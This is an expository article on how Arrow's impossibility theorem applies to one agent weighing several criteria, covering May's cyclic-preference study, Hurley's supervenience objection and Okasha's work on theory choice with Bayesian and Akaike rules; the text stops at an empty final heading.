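# Arrow's theorem within one agent: combining several values or criteria into one ranking

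## 1951–1954: Arrow's theorem and May's application to a single chooser

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem, a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. Suppose several people each rank the same policies or candidates from better to worse, and they want a procedure for turning any such set of rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow proved that with three or more things to rank, every procedure breaks at least one of a handful of conditions that each look modest on their own.

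The rankings in Arrow's theorem need not come from different people. Someone comparing job offers may rank them one way by pay, another way by interest and a third way by distance from home. A scientist may compare theories by accuracy and by simplicity, and a philosopher may compare lives by pleasure and by knowledge. In each case one agent has several rankings and needs to combine them into one. In 1954, three years after Arrow's book, the mathematician Kenneth May replaced voters with criteria and argued that people who choose by several criteria will often have circular preferences. Philosophers and economists have since disagreed about which of Arrow's conditions are reasonable for a single agent, and about what that would imply for the agent's preferences if all of them are.

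### Arrow's conditions for one person's criteria

Options are the things to be ranked, and a criterion is any value, reason or dimension by which the agent ranks them. An ordering is a ranking, possibly with ties, that is complete (it compares every pair of options) and transitive (whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z). A profile is a list of orderings of all the options, one for each criterion. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one overall ordering.

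The profiles hold rankings and nothing more. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he left strength of preference out of his framework. The parallel thought about one person is that intelligence and money have no common unit. (Later writers put scores in place of rankings, which changes the problem considerably.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement of the theorem, which has five conditions. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, restates them for criteria, as follows.

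For every profile it accepts, the rule must return an ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking. This rules out cycles, in which x is above y, y above z, and z above x.

The domain must be unrestricted, meaning that the rule has to work for every possible profile. Three options have 13 possible orderings if ties are allowed, so three criteria give 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, profiles. Arrow imposed this condition because we look for a procedure before we know people's tastes. Similarly, a single person might settle how to combine intelligence, looks and wealth before finding out how the available partners compare. The options stay fixed, and only the criteria's rankings of them vary from profile to profile. The philosopher Susan Hurley later objected to this assumption.

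Weak Pareto is the condition that an option better on every criterion is better overall. It doesn't apply when the criteria disagree about which of two options is better.

Independence requires the overall ranking of two options, x and y, to depend only on how each criterion ranks those two, wherever a third option z stands. It does not require a rule to treat different pairs alike. Independence alone would allow intelligence to settle every comparison between x and y while wealth settled every comparison between y and z.

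Lastly, there must be no dictator. A criterion is a dictator if, whenever it ranks one option strictly above another, the overall ranking does too. Other criteria can then matter only as tie-breakers. Someone who always chooses the more intelligent partner, and considers wealth only when two partners are equally intelligent, has made intelligence a dictator.

### A choice of partner

May's own example was a choice among three possible spouses. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, reproduce the descriptions:

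| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The partners rank x, y, z by intelligence; y, z, x by looks; and z, x, y by wealth. Each of these rankings is transitive.

Suppose the chooser prefers whichever partner is better on most of the three criteria. Partner x is ahead of y on intelligence and wealth, so x beats y. Partner y is ahead of z on intelligence and looks, so y beats z. If the overall ranking were transitive, x would then beat z, but z is better looking and richer than x, so z beats x. The result is a cycle with no best partner, because whichever one the chooser picks, another is better on two of the three criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785, and it is usually called the paradox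 of voting.

Insisting on a bigger majority does not remove the trouble. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a chooser with a dozen equally important criteria who prefers one option to another when it is ahead on at least eleven. It would be hard to resist such a lopsided score. With twelve options, though, the criteria can be arranged so that each option beats the next by eleven to one and the last beats the first by the same margin. (Let each criterion use the same circular order of the options and start one place further round.)

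Other rules avoid the cycle but violate a different condition. The Borda count gives a partner three points for first place on a criterion, two for second and one for third. Here every partner gets six points, and the result is a three-way tie, which is an ordering. But suppose the ranking by looks were y, x, z instead. x and y are in the same order as before on every criterion, yet x now has seven points to y's six. The Borda count violates independence because the change in z's position turned a tie between x and y into a win for x. A chooser could also rank the partners alphabetically, whatever their qualities. That rule always produces an ordering, satisfies independence and has no dictator, but it violates weak Pareto because it would put x above a partner who was better on every criterion.

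### Why every rule fails

Arrow started from the conditions and asked which rules satisfy them. This let him show that all rules fail, which trying rules one after another could never do. The proof is short for two criteria and three options.

The aim is to show that one criterion is a dictator under any rule that accepts every profile, always returns an ordering, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence.

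Since the domain is unrestricted, the rule must handle profiles in which criterion 1 puts x above y and criterion 2 puts y above x. Since the output is complete, the rule must rank x above y, rank y above x, or tie them. Suppose it ranks x above y. By independence, it then ranks x above y at every profile with this conflict, wherever the criteria place z.

If z is below y on both criteria, criterion 1 has the order x, y, z, and criterion 2 has y at the top, with x and z below it in either order or tied. Overall, x is above y by the supposition and y is above z by weak Pareto, so x is above z by transitivity. By independence, the overall ranking of x and z depends only on how the two criteria rank that pair. Therefore, whenever criterion 1 puts x above z, x is above z overall, however criterion 2 ranks them.

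A similar step shows that criterion 1 also decides z over y. If criterion 1 has the order z, x, y and criterion 2 ranks x below both z and y, then both criteria rank z above x, and by weak Pareto z is above x overall. By the supposition x is above y overall, so z is above y overall, however criterion 2 ranks those two.

These two steps cover every pair. Starting from x over y, they gave x over z and z over y. Applied to x over z, with y as the extra option, they give x over y (now without any assumption about criterion 2) and y over z. From y over z, placing x below z on both criteria gives y over x. From z over y, placing x below y on both gives z over x. Criterion 1 therefore decides all six comparisons, so it is a dictator. If y had ranked above x in the original conflict, the same reasoning with the labels exchanged would have made criterion 2 the dictator.

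The remaining possibility is a tie, which is also impossible, though it looks like the fair answer when two criteria disagree. Suppose x and y tie whenever criterion 1 prefers x and criterion 2 prefers y. Let criterion 1 have the order x, y, z and criterion 2 the order y, z, x. Weak Pareto puts y above z, and x ties with y, so x is above z overall, even though only criterion 1 prefers x to z. The argument began from this same situation, with y in place of z, and it showed that criterion 1 is a dictator. But then x must be above y, which contradicts the tie.

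With more than two criteria, the same steps apply to groups of criteria. A group is decisive if an option that is better on every criterion in the group is always better overall. By weak Pareto, all the criteria together are decisive. Any decisive group of two or more criteria also contains a smaller decisive group, as May's example of the partners shows. Suppose intelligence and looks together are decisive. Both rank y above z, so y is above z overall. If x is also above z overall, then intelligence alone has decided that comparison against looks and wealth. If x is not above z, then y must be above x, and looks alone has decided that comparison against intelligence and wealth. In either case a single criterion has decided one comparison against all the others, and the steps above extend its power to every other comparison. A larger group can be split in two and treated the same way. Because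 there are finitely many criteria, repeating this leaves a single decisive criterion, the dictator.

Independence seemed to allow a rule to decide one pair by intelligence and another by wealth. The proof shows that transitivity and weak Pareto together prevent this, because the overall comparisons among three options must be transitive, and that is guaranteed for every profile only if the same criterion decides all three.

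### May's students

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, combined this theoretical argument with evidence about what people choose. He asked 62 college students to choose between each pair of the three partners. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 17 of them gave cyclic answers, and all 17 chose x over y, y over z and z over x, which in each pair is the partner favored by a majority of the criteria. The other 45 gave transitive answers; 21 ranked the partners from most to least intelligent, and 24 ranked them in other orders.

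The direction of the cycles matters more than their number. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so 62 students tossing a coin for every answer would produce about 15 cycles, close to the 17 May found. But each of those cycles would be equally likely to run in either direction, and the chance that all 17 would go the way of the majority of criteria is about one in 131,000. May took the pattern as evidence that these students were choosing by majority.

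A less crude kind of chance is much harder to rule out. Suppose every student answered the three questions independently, with a 78 percent chance of choosing x over y, a 78 percent chance of choosing y over z and a 45 percent chance of choosing z over x. Among 62 students, the expected result would be about 17 cycles in May's direction, about 21 rankings by intelligence and fewer than two cycles the other way. That is close to what May found, even though no student in this example has a settled cyclic preference. May had only one set of answers per student, so his evidence cannot distinguish settled cyclic preferences from answers that vary randomly around a tendency the students share.

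The choices were also hypothetical, so the students had nothing to lose by a careless answer, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit call the study informal. The students had to name a partner in each pair, so one who found two partners equally attractive, or could not compare them, would still have recorded what looks like a strict preference. Descriptions such as "intelligent" and "fairly intelligent" also give little idea of how large the differences are, which makes counting criteria more tempting than it would be with people one had met. The experiment does show that a fair number of people, asked about pairs in this way, give answers that no single ranking can reproduce, although nearly three quarters of the students arrived at an ordering.

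### From cycles to utility functions

May concluded from these results that in many economic situations neither ordinal nor cardinal utility theory captures people's existing preferences even approximately. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a student who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, x's number would have to be greater than y's, y's greater than z's, and z's greater than x's, which is impossible. Ordinal utilities represent only the order of preferences, while cardinal utilities also represent the size of the differences, but both require the order to be transitive. May held that cycles arise naturally from choosing by several criteria and need not be attributed to carelessness.

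May's argument rests partly on his definition of preference. Nurmi explains in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that May counted a person as preferring x to y if, when offered just those two under given experimental conditions, the person is more likely to choose x. The choice between x and z is then separate from the choices between x and y and between y and z, because the person faces different options each time. Nurmi quotes May as saying that transitivity "must be established, if at all, by empirical observation."

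This definition is reasonable for an experimenter, but it counts some preferences as cyclic that some people would say are not. Someone's priorities might change with mood, so that only intelligence counts a third of the time, only looks another third, and only wealth the rest. At every moment this person has a transitive ranking. Over many occasions, though, the person chooses x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. That is a cyclic preference by May's definition, but one could just as well describe the person as switching among three transitive orderings.

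Later experimenters have therefore asked the same people the same questions repeatedly, and most of their results go against May's "many". Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, looked for the cycles that majority rule predicts, using choices with uncertain outcomes. They estimated the error rate on each question from how often people reversed their own answers, and allowed each person's true preferences to be cyclic. Very few people repeated a cyclic pattern. The review *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) covered data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference. *Transitive Mate Preferences* comes nearest to May's own question. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, and all four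 transitive models tested accounted for the choices better than the four models that allow cycles.

The evidence is mixed. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2016) reports that, in choices between simple lotteries, cycles could be the most common pattern even after allowing for transitive preferences with random variation. Stable cycles therefore seem to exist, and experimenters seem able to elicit them with suitable options. But May's account looks too strong as a description of how people usually choose among options with several good and bad points.

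None of this bears on the theorem, which concerns rules and does not predict behaviour. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May read Arrow's result as an argument that intransitive preferences are to be expected when criteria conflict. That reading assumes that people satisfy all the other conditions, which means they have a rule for every profile, respect weak Pareto and independence, and let no criterion dictate. The experiment tested hardly any of this, because it used a single profile. Weak Pareto did not apply, since no partner was better than another on all three criteria. Independence could not be tested, because it compares what a person does at two profiles and the students saw only one. Even the 21 who ranked by intelligence may not have treated it as a dictator. They may have weighed all three criteria and found that intelligence decided this case, and only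 asking them about partners with different qualities could have settled the question.

A chooser can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions without having cyclic preferences. Consider a cautious chooser who puts one option above another only if it is better on every criterion, and otherwise treats the two as level. This rule works for every profile, satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and has no dictator. It never produces a cycle of strict preferences, and it ranks May's three partners level. But its ties are not transitive. If one criterion ranks the options x, y, z and another ranks them y, z, x, then y is above z, but x is level with both. Arrow's requirement of an ordering excludes this too, so the rule is not a counterexample to his theorem. The rule also lets any single criterion block a strict preference. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that something similar holds for every rule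 that keeps Arrow's other conditions and relaxes only the transitivity of ties: there is always some group, possibly everyone, whose unanimous strict preferences prevail and each of whose members has a veto. A chooser with many criteria who followed such a rule would avoid cycles but would very often have no strict preference between options.

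## 1964–1989: Coherent preferences and Hurley's objection

May thought that cyclic preferences were a natural result of choosing by several criteria. In a six-page reply in 1964, *The Irrationality of Intransitivity*, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that such preferences are irrational. His view fits almost all standard theories of choice, which include transitivity as an axiom. Most people seem to share it too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that people generally want their choices to be transitive and are disturbed to learn that they are not.

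Cyclic preferences are easier to defend in a group than in a single agent. The economist James Buchanan had complained in 1954 that Arrow required societies to have a property that belongs to individual choice. A committee whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A has not contradicted itself, because different members make up each majority. A single agent with the same cycle lacks this defense, because one person holds all three preferences.

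The simplest argument against cyclic preferences is that someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, when choosing from all three, will prefer another option to whichever one they take. May could answer that he defines preference only for choices between two options, so a choice from three is a separate matter. This answer makes the cycle consistent, but it leaves the agent without guidance when choosing from more than two options.

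### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they can cost the agent money. Suppose an agent with this cycle owns car y and will pay a dollar to exchange any car for one they prefer. A dealer trades them x for y, then z for x, and finally y for z, charging a dollar each time. The agent now has the original car back and is three dollars poorer. Because their preferences have not changed, the dealer can repeat the same trades.

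The standard reply is that a sensible agent would foresee this. Suppose the agent knows that the dealer will make these three offers in turn and leave at the first refusal. An agent who accepts z will then accept y, because they prefer y to z. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping x and ending up with y, and the agent prefers x. So they pay one dollar for x and refuse z, which leaves them with a car they prefer to y and their cyclic preferences intact. The reply requires the agent to know the dealer's plans, and it works less well against a dealer who keeps returning with new offers.

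Bar-Hillel and Margalit have a different answer. They accept that cyclic preferences often carry penalties, of which the money pump is one, but a penalty is only a nuisance and does not prove that the preference is irrational. Removing the cycle may carry worse penalties. (An agent could always get rid of one by ignoring criteria that matter.)

A more everyday penalty is that the agent's choice depends on the order in which it compares the options. Suppose a shopper with the same cycle discards each option as soon as another beats it. If the shopper compares y with z first, y survives and then loses to x. Starting with x and z leads to y, and starting with x and y leads to z. Someone else, such as a salesperson, could therefore determine what the shopper buys by choosing which pair comes first.

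In the second edition of his book, in 1963, Arrow defended transitivity on this same ground, that it makes a choice independent of the path taken to it. The economist Charles Plott developed the idea ten years later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analysis shows that path independence requires only strict preferences to be transitive, whereas Arrow also required ties to be. These practical arguments therefore count against cycles but don't show that an agent needs a full ordering.

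### Four ways of combining criteria

If Arrow's theorem applies to a single agent, the agent has to give up one of its conditions, and the cost depends on which.

An agent who ranks options by the majority of criteria is not guaranteed an ordering, because majority rule can produce a cycle. Such cycles may be rare. With three options and three criteria that have no ties, only 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce one.

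Another agent might, like the cautious chooser described above, rank one option over another only when all the criteria agree, but leave the remaining pairs unranked instead of tied. This agent's preferences never form a cycle, but the agent often has no preference between two options, and a series of exchanges can leave them worse off. Suppose again that one criterion ranks three options x, y, z and another ranks them y, z, x, so that y is above z and x is unranked against either. The agent starts with y and, seeing no objection to either exchange, swaps y for x and then x for z. They now have something worse than y by both criteria. They could avoid this by remembering that they once had y and refusing anything worse, but then their choice between x and z would depend on their history as well as on the two options.

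A third agent puts the criteria in a strict order of priority. This satisfies all the other conditions but makes the first criterion a dictator. No gain on any other criterion can make up for the smallest loss on the first. Someone who puts pay first will take a miserable job over a delightful one if it pays a dollar more a year.

How bad such dominance is depends on the criteria. Binder (2014), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, notes that David Kelsey discussed in 1986 how counterintuitive it becomes when the agent's objectives are very narrow. An agent who puts moral duty before everything else is easier to understand than one who puts legroom first.

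People often soften a strict priority by ignoring small differences on the first criterion, and this can bring the cycles back. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a rule that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in 1969. An employer hires the candidate with the higher IQ, unless the scores differ by less than three points, and then hires the more experienced one. Suppose the first candidate has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, the second has 117 and three years, and the third has 119 and no experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on IQ. Tversky selected people who seemed to choose this way and successfully predicted their cycles.

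The last agent scores options by rank, as in the Borda count. With four options, first place on a criterion earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. Suppose two criteria rank the options in the order x, y, z, w. The table gives the totals for two rankings by the third criterion.

| Third criterion's ranking | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y, x, z, w | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
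| y, z, w, x | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

In the first case x beats y by 8 to 7, and in the second y beats x by 7 to 6. In both cases, the same two criteria rank x above y and the third ranks y above x. The agent's preference reverses because the positions of z and w in the criteria's rankings differ between the cases, which violates independence.

This is less clearly a fault in one person than in an election. One argument for independence is that rules which violate it encourage strategic voting, because a voter can hurt a strong rival to their favorite by falsely ranking it last. Criteria don't vote strategically, so this argument doesn't apply within one agent. The fact that x fell to last place might even be useful information. If x has become much worse by the third criterion, the agent has some reason to reconsider how x compares with y. But the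 Borda count treats this case the same as one in which x is unchanged and z and w have improved, which gives the agent no such reason.

The count also makes the agent sensitive to which options are available. In the second case, y is ahead while all four options are on the list. If z and w drop out, x beats y on two criteria out of three. (Strictly speaking, this is a separate problem, because Arrow's independence condition compares profiles of a fixed list of options.)

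### Hurley's objection

Susan Hurley thought that Arrow's theorem does not apply to conflicts among one person's values, so a single agent does not have to make any of these sacrifices. She argued for this in *Supervenience and the Possibility of Coherence* (1985) and again in *Natural Reasons* (1989), a book that compares conflicts between people with the conflicts one person faces. She objected mainly to unrestricted domain.

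The argument rests on supervenience, the principle that two options cannot differ in value without differing in some non-evaluative feature. If one act is kinder than another, the acts or their circumstances must also differ in some other way, such as what someone said or who got hurt.

A doctor can tell a patient the truth, say nothing, or lie, and honesty ranks the three acts in that order. Unrestricted domain requires a rule for combining honesty with kindness to handle every profile, including one in which the acts are the same but honesty ranks the lie first. That profile is impossible, because the lie could be the most honest of the three only if the doctor said or believed something different, and then it would be a different act. A voter can come to prefer another candidate when none of the candidates has changed, but a criterion cannot, in Hurley's phrase, "change its mind".

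Once we fix the options and their features, each value can rank them in only one way, so only one profile is possible. The proof of Arrow's theorem needs many profiles, because it keeps fixed how the criteria rank x and y while moving z up and down in their rankings. This works for voters, whose preferences can vary while the options stay the same, but not for Hurley's values.

The argument works best for criteria that depend entirely on features of the options. Wealth is one, since May's poor partner could not outrank the rich one on wealth without becoming a different prospect. Looks are a harder case, because a person can come to find a face attractive without any change in the face, so the same three partners could be ranked in a different order. Counting the chooser's taste among the relevant features would preserve supervenience, but the ranking of the same partners by looks would still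 have changed, which is the kind of variation that Arrow's condition describes.

Arrow's own reason for the condition was ignorance. If an agent does not know which of three jobs will be the most interesting, several profiles are possible for all the agent knows. This justifies a wider domain than Hurley's single profile, but not an unrestricted one, because an agent who knows that an act is a lie does not need a ranking for the case where it is the most honest option. Arrow accepted such restrictions, writing that if we know each person cares only about their own consumption, the rule needs to cover only preferences of that type.

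Binder cites Hurley's objection but keeps unrestricted domain, partly because a method of combining values should work for people with different values. That is a reasonable requirement for a general theory of how people form preferences, but it is not obvious why someone with a particular set of values should need a method that would also suit everyone else. Hurley's argument seems right about values like honesty, and Morreau later made a similar argument about scientific theories.

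### Impossibility with a single profile

The natural reply is that impossibility theorems also exist for a single profile. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved such theorems in 1976. Independence constrains nothing when there is only one profile, so they replaced it with neutrality, which applies across different pairs of options within that profile. If every criterion ranks x against y just as it ranks z against w, then the overall ranking of x and y must match that of z and w.

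For example, an agent might compare three jobs on pay and interest. Job a pays the most, followed by b and then c. Job b is the most interesting, followed by c and then a. Since b is better than c on both criteria, weak Pareto ranks b above c overall. The criteria conflict in the same way over the other two pairs, because a pays more than b and c but is less interesting than both. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to settle both conflicts the same way.

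If pay wins both times, the overall ranking is a, b, c, which is the ranking by pay. If interest wins both times, it is b, c, a, which is the ranking by interest. If both conflicts end in ties, a is level with b, and b is above c, so transitivity puts a above c. But a and c were supposed to tie. The only orderings left are those in which one criterion dictates. (With more criteria, the theorems need a profile with enough options, ranked in enough different ways, to supply every pattern that the proof uses.)

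Supervenience does not directly block this argument, because the argument never requires the criteria to rank the same options differently. Whether the argument applies to a single agent depends on whether the agent should accept neutrality.

Suppose job a pays $90,000, b pays $85,000 and c pays $40,000. Job b is fascinating and the other two are dull, though c is very slightly less dull than a. Many people would put b first, because it is far more interesting than a and pays only $5,000 less. They would put a second, because it pays more than twice as much as c and is hardly any duller. This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies weak Pareto, and differs from both the ranking by pay and the ranking by interest. Neutrality rules it out because it orders a and b by interest but a and c by pay.

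Hurley held that the conditions behind the single-profile theorems conflict with supervenience in much the same way as unrestricted domain does. The value of an option depends on its features, but under neutrality the overall ranking depends only on how each criterion ranks the options. Two conflicts with the same pattern of rankings must therefore be resolved the same way, however different the options are.

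Paul Samuelson had made a similar complaint about neutrality in social choice in 1977. A small transfer of money from a rich person to a poor one can produce the same pattern of preferences as the reverse transfer, since in each case the person who gains is in favor and the person who loses is against. Neutrality then allows a society to approve the first transfer only if it also approves the second, a restriction that Arrow's independence condition does not impose.

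Supervenience does not strictly contradict neutrality, though. It requires options with the same features to have the same value, but does not constrain how options with different features compare. An agent who always ranked the better-paid job higher would satisfy both principles. To reject neutrality, Hurley needs the further claim that how a conflict should be resolved depends on features such as the size of a pay gap, and not only on which job pays more. That claim is very plausible, as the three jobs suggest, but it is about what makes options better and does not follow from supervenience alone.

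Rejecting neutrality altogether would also be a mistake. An agent free to settle every conflict separately could let interest outweigh pay in one choice and pay outweigh interest in another that was almost identical. Morreau suggests that neutrality restricted to sufficiently similar cases is part of what makes a procedure principled. The restriction would allow the sensible ranking of the three jobs, since a $5,000 difference is not similar to a $50,000 one. But to apply it, the agent needs to know which conflicts are similar, and a list of rankings does not contain that information.

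### Coherence without a method

Hurley's argument leaves many rankings of May's three partners open to the chooser. All 13 possible orderings of x, y and z satisfy weak Pareto, because the three criteria do not all agree on any pair. Three of the orderings are the criteria's own rankings by intelligence, looks and wealth. The other ten have no dictator, and independence holds trivially because there is only one profile. The chooser can adopt any of the ten and have coherent preferences.

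Even the three remaining orderings may be harmless. The social choice theorist Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that a dictator in a single profile is only someone whose preferences match the outcome, and who may have been on the winning side every time. Likewise, for those of May's students who ranked the partners by intelligence, that criterion may just have agreed with the winning side in each comparison.

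Coherence is thus easy to achieve here, and the conditions do not narrow the choice. Some of the ten orderings put x first and others put x last. Hurley's argument removes one reason for thinking that an agent with several values must be incoherent, but it does not show which coherent ranking the agent should have.

It doesn't rescue every rule either. Someone who goes by the majority of criteria still has a cycle among May's partners, because the one possible profile is the one that produces it. Going by the majority avoids cycles only if the actual profile has a suitable structure. The economist Duncan Black described one in 1948. The options lie along a line, and each criterion has a favorite point on it and ranks options lower the further they are from that point in either direction. Someone deciding how large a house to buy might have one criterion that favors the smallest, another the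 largest and a third something in between. With an odd number of such criteria, going by the majority always produces an ordering, with the middle criterion's favorite at the top. Supervenience fixes each criterion's ranking, but it gives no reason to expect the rankings to fit together this way.

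## 2011–2015: Okasha on choosing between theories and measuring the criteria

Scientists also combine several criteria when they compare theories. In a 1977 essay, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five that they share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He held that nothing in science settles how to weigh them against one another. One astronomer may care more about accuracy and another about simplicity, so they may prefer different theories on the same evidence without either being irrational.

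Kuhn thought that there are many acceptable rules for choosing between theories, each with its own weights, and that scientists have no neutral way to choose among these rules. He did not think that every rule is acceptable, and presumably he would have rejected one that violated weak Pareto.

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) argued that Arrow's theorem points to the opposite of Kuhn's problem, namely that there are no acceptable rules for choosing between theories, rather than many. A rule that combines each criterion's ranking of three or more theories can't meet all of Arrow's conditions, which Okasha found as reasonable for theory choice as for voting. Kuhn's problem could be addressed by looking for further conditions that narrow down the rules, or by accepting that rational scientists can use different ones, but neither remedy helps if no rule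 is acceptable.

Kuhn's examples mostly involve two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston, and with only two theories majority rule satisfies all the conditions. But scientists often have to compare more than two. Someone who finds two correlated variables already has three hypotheses, because the first variable may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

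Okasha rejects dropping the condition against dictators, though an empiricist might prefer to do so. Fit with the data would then come first, and simplicity would only break ties, as in the strict priorities described earlier. His objection is that real data contain noise. Suppose two quantities are related by a straight line, and a scientist has ten slightly inaccurate measurements. A polynomial with ten adjustable parameters can pass through all ten points, so it fits the data better than any straight line. But it does this by fitting the errors, so it will usually predict the next measurement worse. Statisticians call this overfitting. Morreau adds that the reason to balance fit against simplicity is accuracy, so even a scientist who cares about nothing else should not always put fit with the existing data first.

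### Scores in place of rankings

Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that Arrow's rules use too little information because they take only rankings as input. Sen replaced each ranking with a list of scores, one for each option. Weak Pareto and the condition against dictators stay the same, but independence now requires the overall ranking of x and y to depend only on the scores of x and y.

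Writing down numbers does not by itself add information. If the numbers record only an order, then scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as scores of 100, 7 and 0, and a rule should treat them alike. Sen therefore required a rule to ignore any change of scale that carries no information. The type of scale determines which changes those are:

- An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order.
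- An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows multiplying all the scores by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero and allows only the multiplication.
- An absolute scale, such as a count of objects, allows no change at all.

Comparability also depends on whether each criterion's scale can change separately. If it can, a score of 6 on one criterion can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 5 on another, because a change of units could reverse their order. If all the scales have to change together, such comparisons are meaningful, and the criteria are fully comparable.

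Suppose x scores 10 on one criterion and 2 on another, while y scores 4 and 6. One rule adds the two scores and another multiplies them.

| Scores | x | y | Sums | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 2 | 4, 6 | x wins, 12 to 10 | y wins, 24 to 20 |
| Second scale tripled | 10, 6 | 4, 18 | y wins, 22 to 16 | y wins, 72 to 60 |
| 10 added to second scale | 10, 12 | 4, 16 | x wins, 22 to 20 | x wins, 120 to 64 |

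Separate ratio scales and separate interval scales both allow one criterion's scores to be tripled, which is like changing from yards to feet. Adding the scores is then a bad rule, because the winner depends on the choice of unit. If both scales had to change together, tripling them would leave x ahead by 36 to 30, and the rule would be safe. Multiplying the scores gives the same winner after the tripling but not after the addition of 10, which an interval scale allows and a ratio scale does not. Absolute scales allow neither change, so both rules are available.

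The product works on separate ratio scales because it depends on percentage changes. Going from x to y lowers the first score by 60 percent and raises the second by 200 percent, whatever the units. Okasha cites a 1997 result by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark for the claim that this limited comparability is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, provided that no scores are negative. Without that restriction, an option scoring −2 and −3 would have a product of 6 and beat an option scoring 1 and 1, despite being worse on both criteria.

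Arrow's theorem still applies when each criterion is measured on its own separate interval scale. Such a scale shows how large a difference is only relative to other differences on the same scale, and independence prevents the rule from using a third option's scores when it ranks x and y. With only two options, a permitted change of scale can turn scores of 10 and 4 into 1 and 0, or into 1,000 and 0, so the rule can use only which score is higher.

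Full comparability removes this obstacle, so rules such as adding the scores satisfy all of Sen's versions of the conditions. These rules violate Arrow's original independence condition, which also ruled out using the size of a difference. That seems a small loss, since the sensible ranking of the three jobs depended on the size of the pay gaps.

### Bayesian ranking and the Akaike criterion

Whether scientists have suitable scores depends on the criterion. Okasha doubts that anyone can measure differences in fruitfulness, so that criterion is probably ordinal. Statisticians often measure fit by adding the squared distances between a hypothesis's predictions and the data, which gives a ratio scale if the data are lengths. They can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, which gives an absolute scale.

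Okasha's main example is the Bayesian method of ranking theories, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by its likelihood. The prior probability is how probable the theory was before the evidence came in, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true. By Bayes's theorem, the product is proportional to the probability of the theory given the evidence.

Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.2, and theory B has a prior of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.4. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B, so B wins despite its lower prior, and the prior is not a dictator. If B's likelihood were 0.3, its product would be 0.09 and A would win despite its lower likelihood, so the likelihood is not a dictator either. The rule satisfies weak Pareto, because a theory with a higher prior and a higher likelihood has a higher product. It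 also satisfies Sen's version of independence, because comparing A with B requires only their priors and likelihoods.

The Bayesian rule has a restricted domain, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the priors of rival theories cannot add up to more than 1. Okasha proves that these restrictions are not what lets the rule escape Arrow's theorem. Priors and likelihoods that satisfy them can still put the theories in any order on each criterion. A rule that used only the order of the probabilities would therefore still have to handle every profile of rankings, and Arrow's theorem would apply to it.

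Okasha instead credits the absolute scale of probability, on which the numbers themselves are meaningful. In both cases in the example, A has the higher prior and B the higher likelihood, but the winner changes because the size of B's lead changes. Ratios are enough for the rule, as they were for x and y, and a full absolute scale is not needed, because doubling every prior would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged.

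The Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose among models of noisy data, also combines two scores. A model's total is the logarithm of the likelihood of its best-fitting version minus its number of adjustable parameters. A parabola has one more parameter than a straight line, so the parabola ranks higher only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one. Again, neither fit nor simplicity is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because each can be outweighed by the other.

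Other rules also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Squaring the priors before multiplying, or subtracting twice the number of parameters, would equally satisfy weak Pareto, independence and the condition against dictators. Sen's kind of comparability requires only that a comparison stay the same under the permitted changes of scale, so it does not determine how much fit makes up for an extra parameter. Okasha concludes that avoiding Arrow's result in this way seems to bring back Kuhn's problem, because there are many acceptable rules and no way to choose among them.

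Further arguments may narrow the choice. Bayesians can reject the squared priors because the result no longer reflects the probability of the theory given the evidence, and statisticians have arguments for Akaike's penalty. Social choice theorists have found conditions that single out one rule, such as adding up everyone's utility, but Okasha doubts that those conditions make sense for theories. A scientist weighing scope against fruitfulness can't appeal to anything comparable to Bayes's theorem.

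### How often the scores are available

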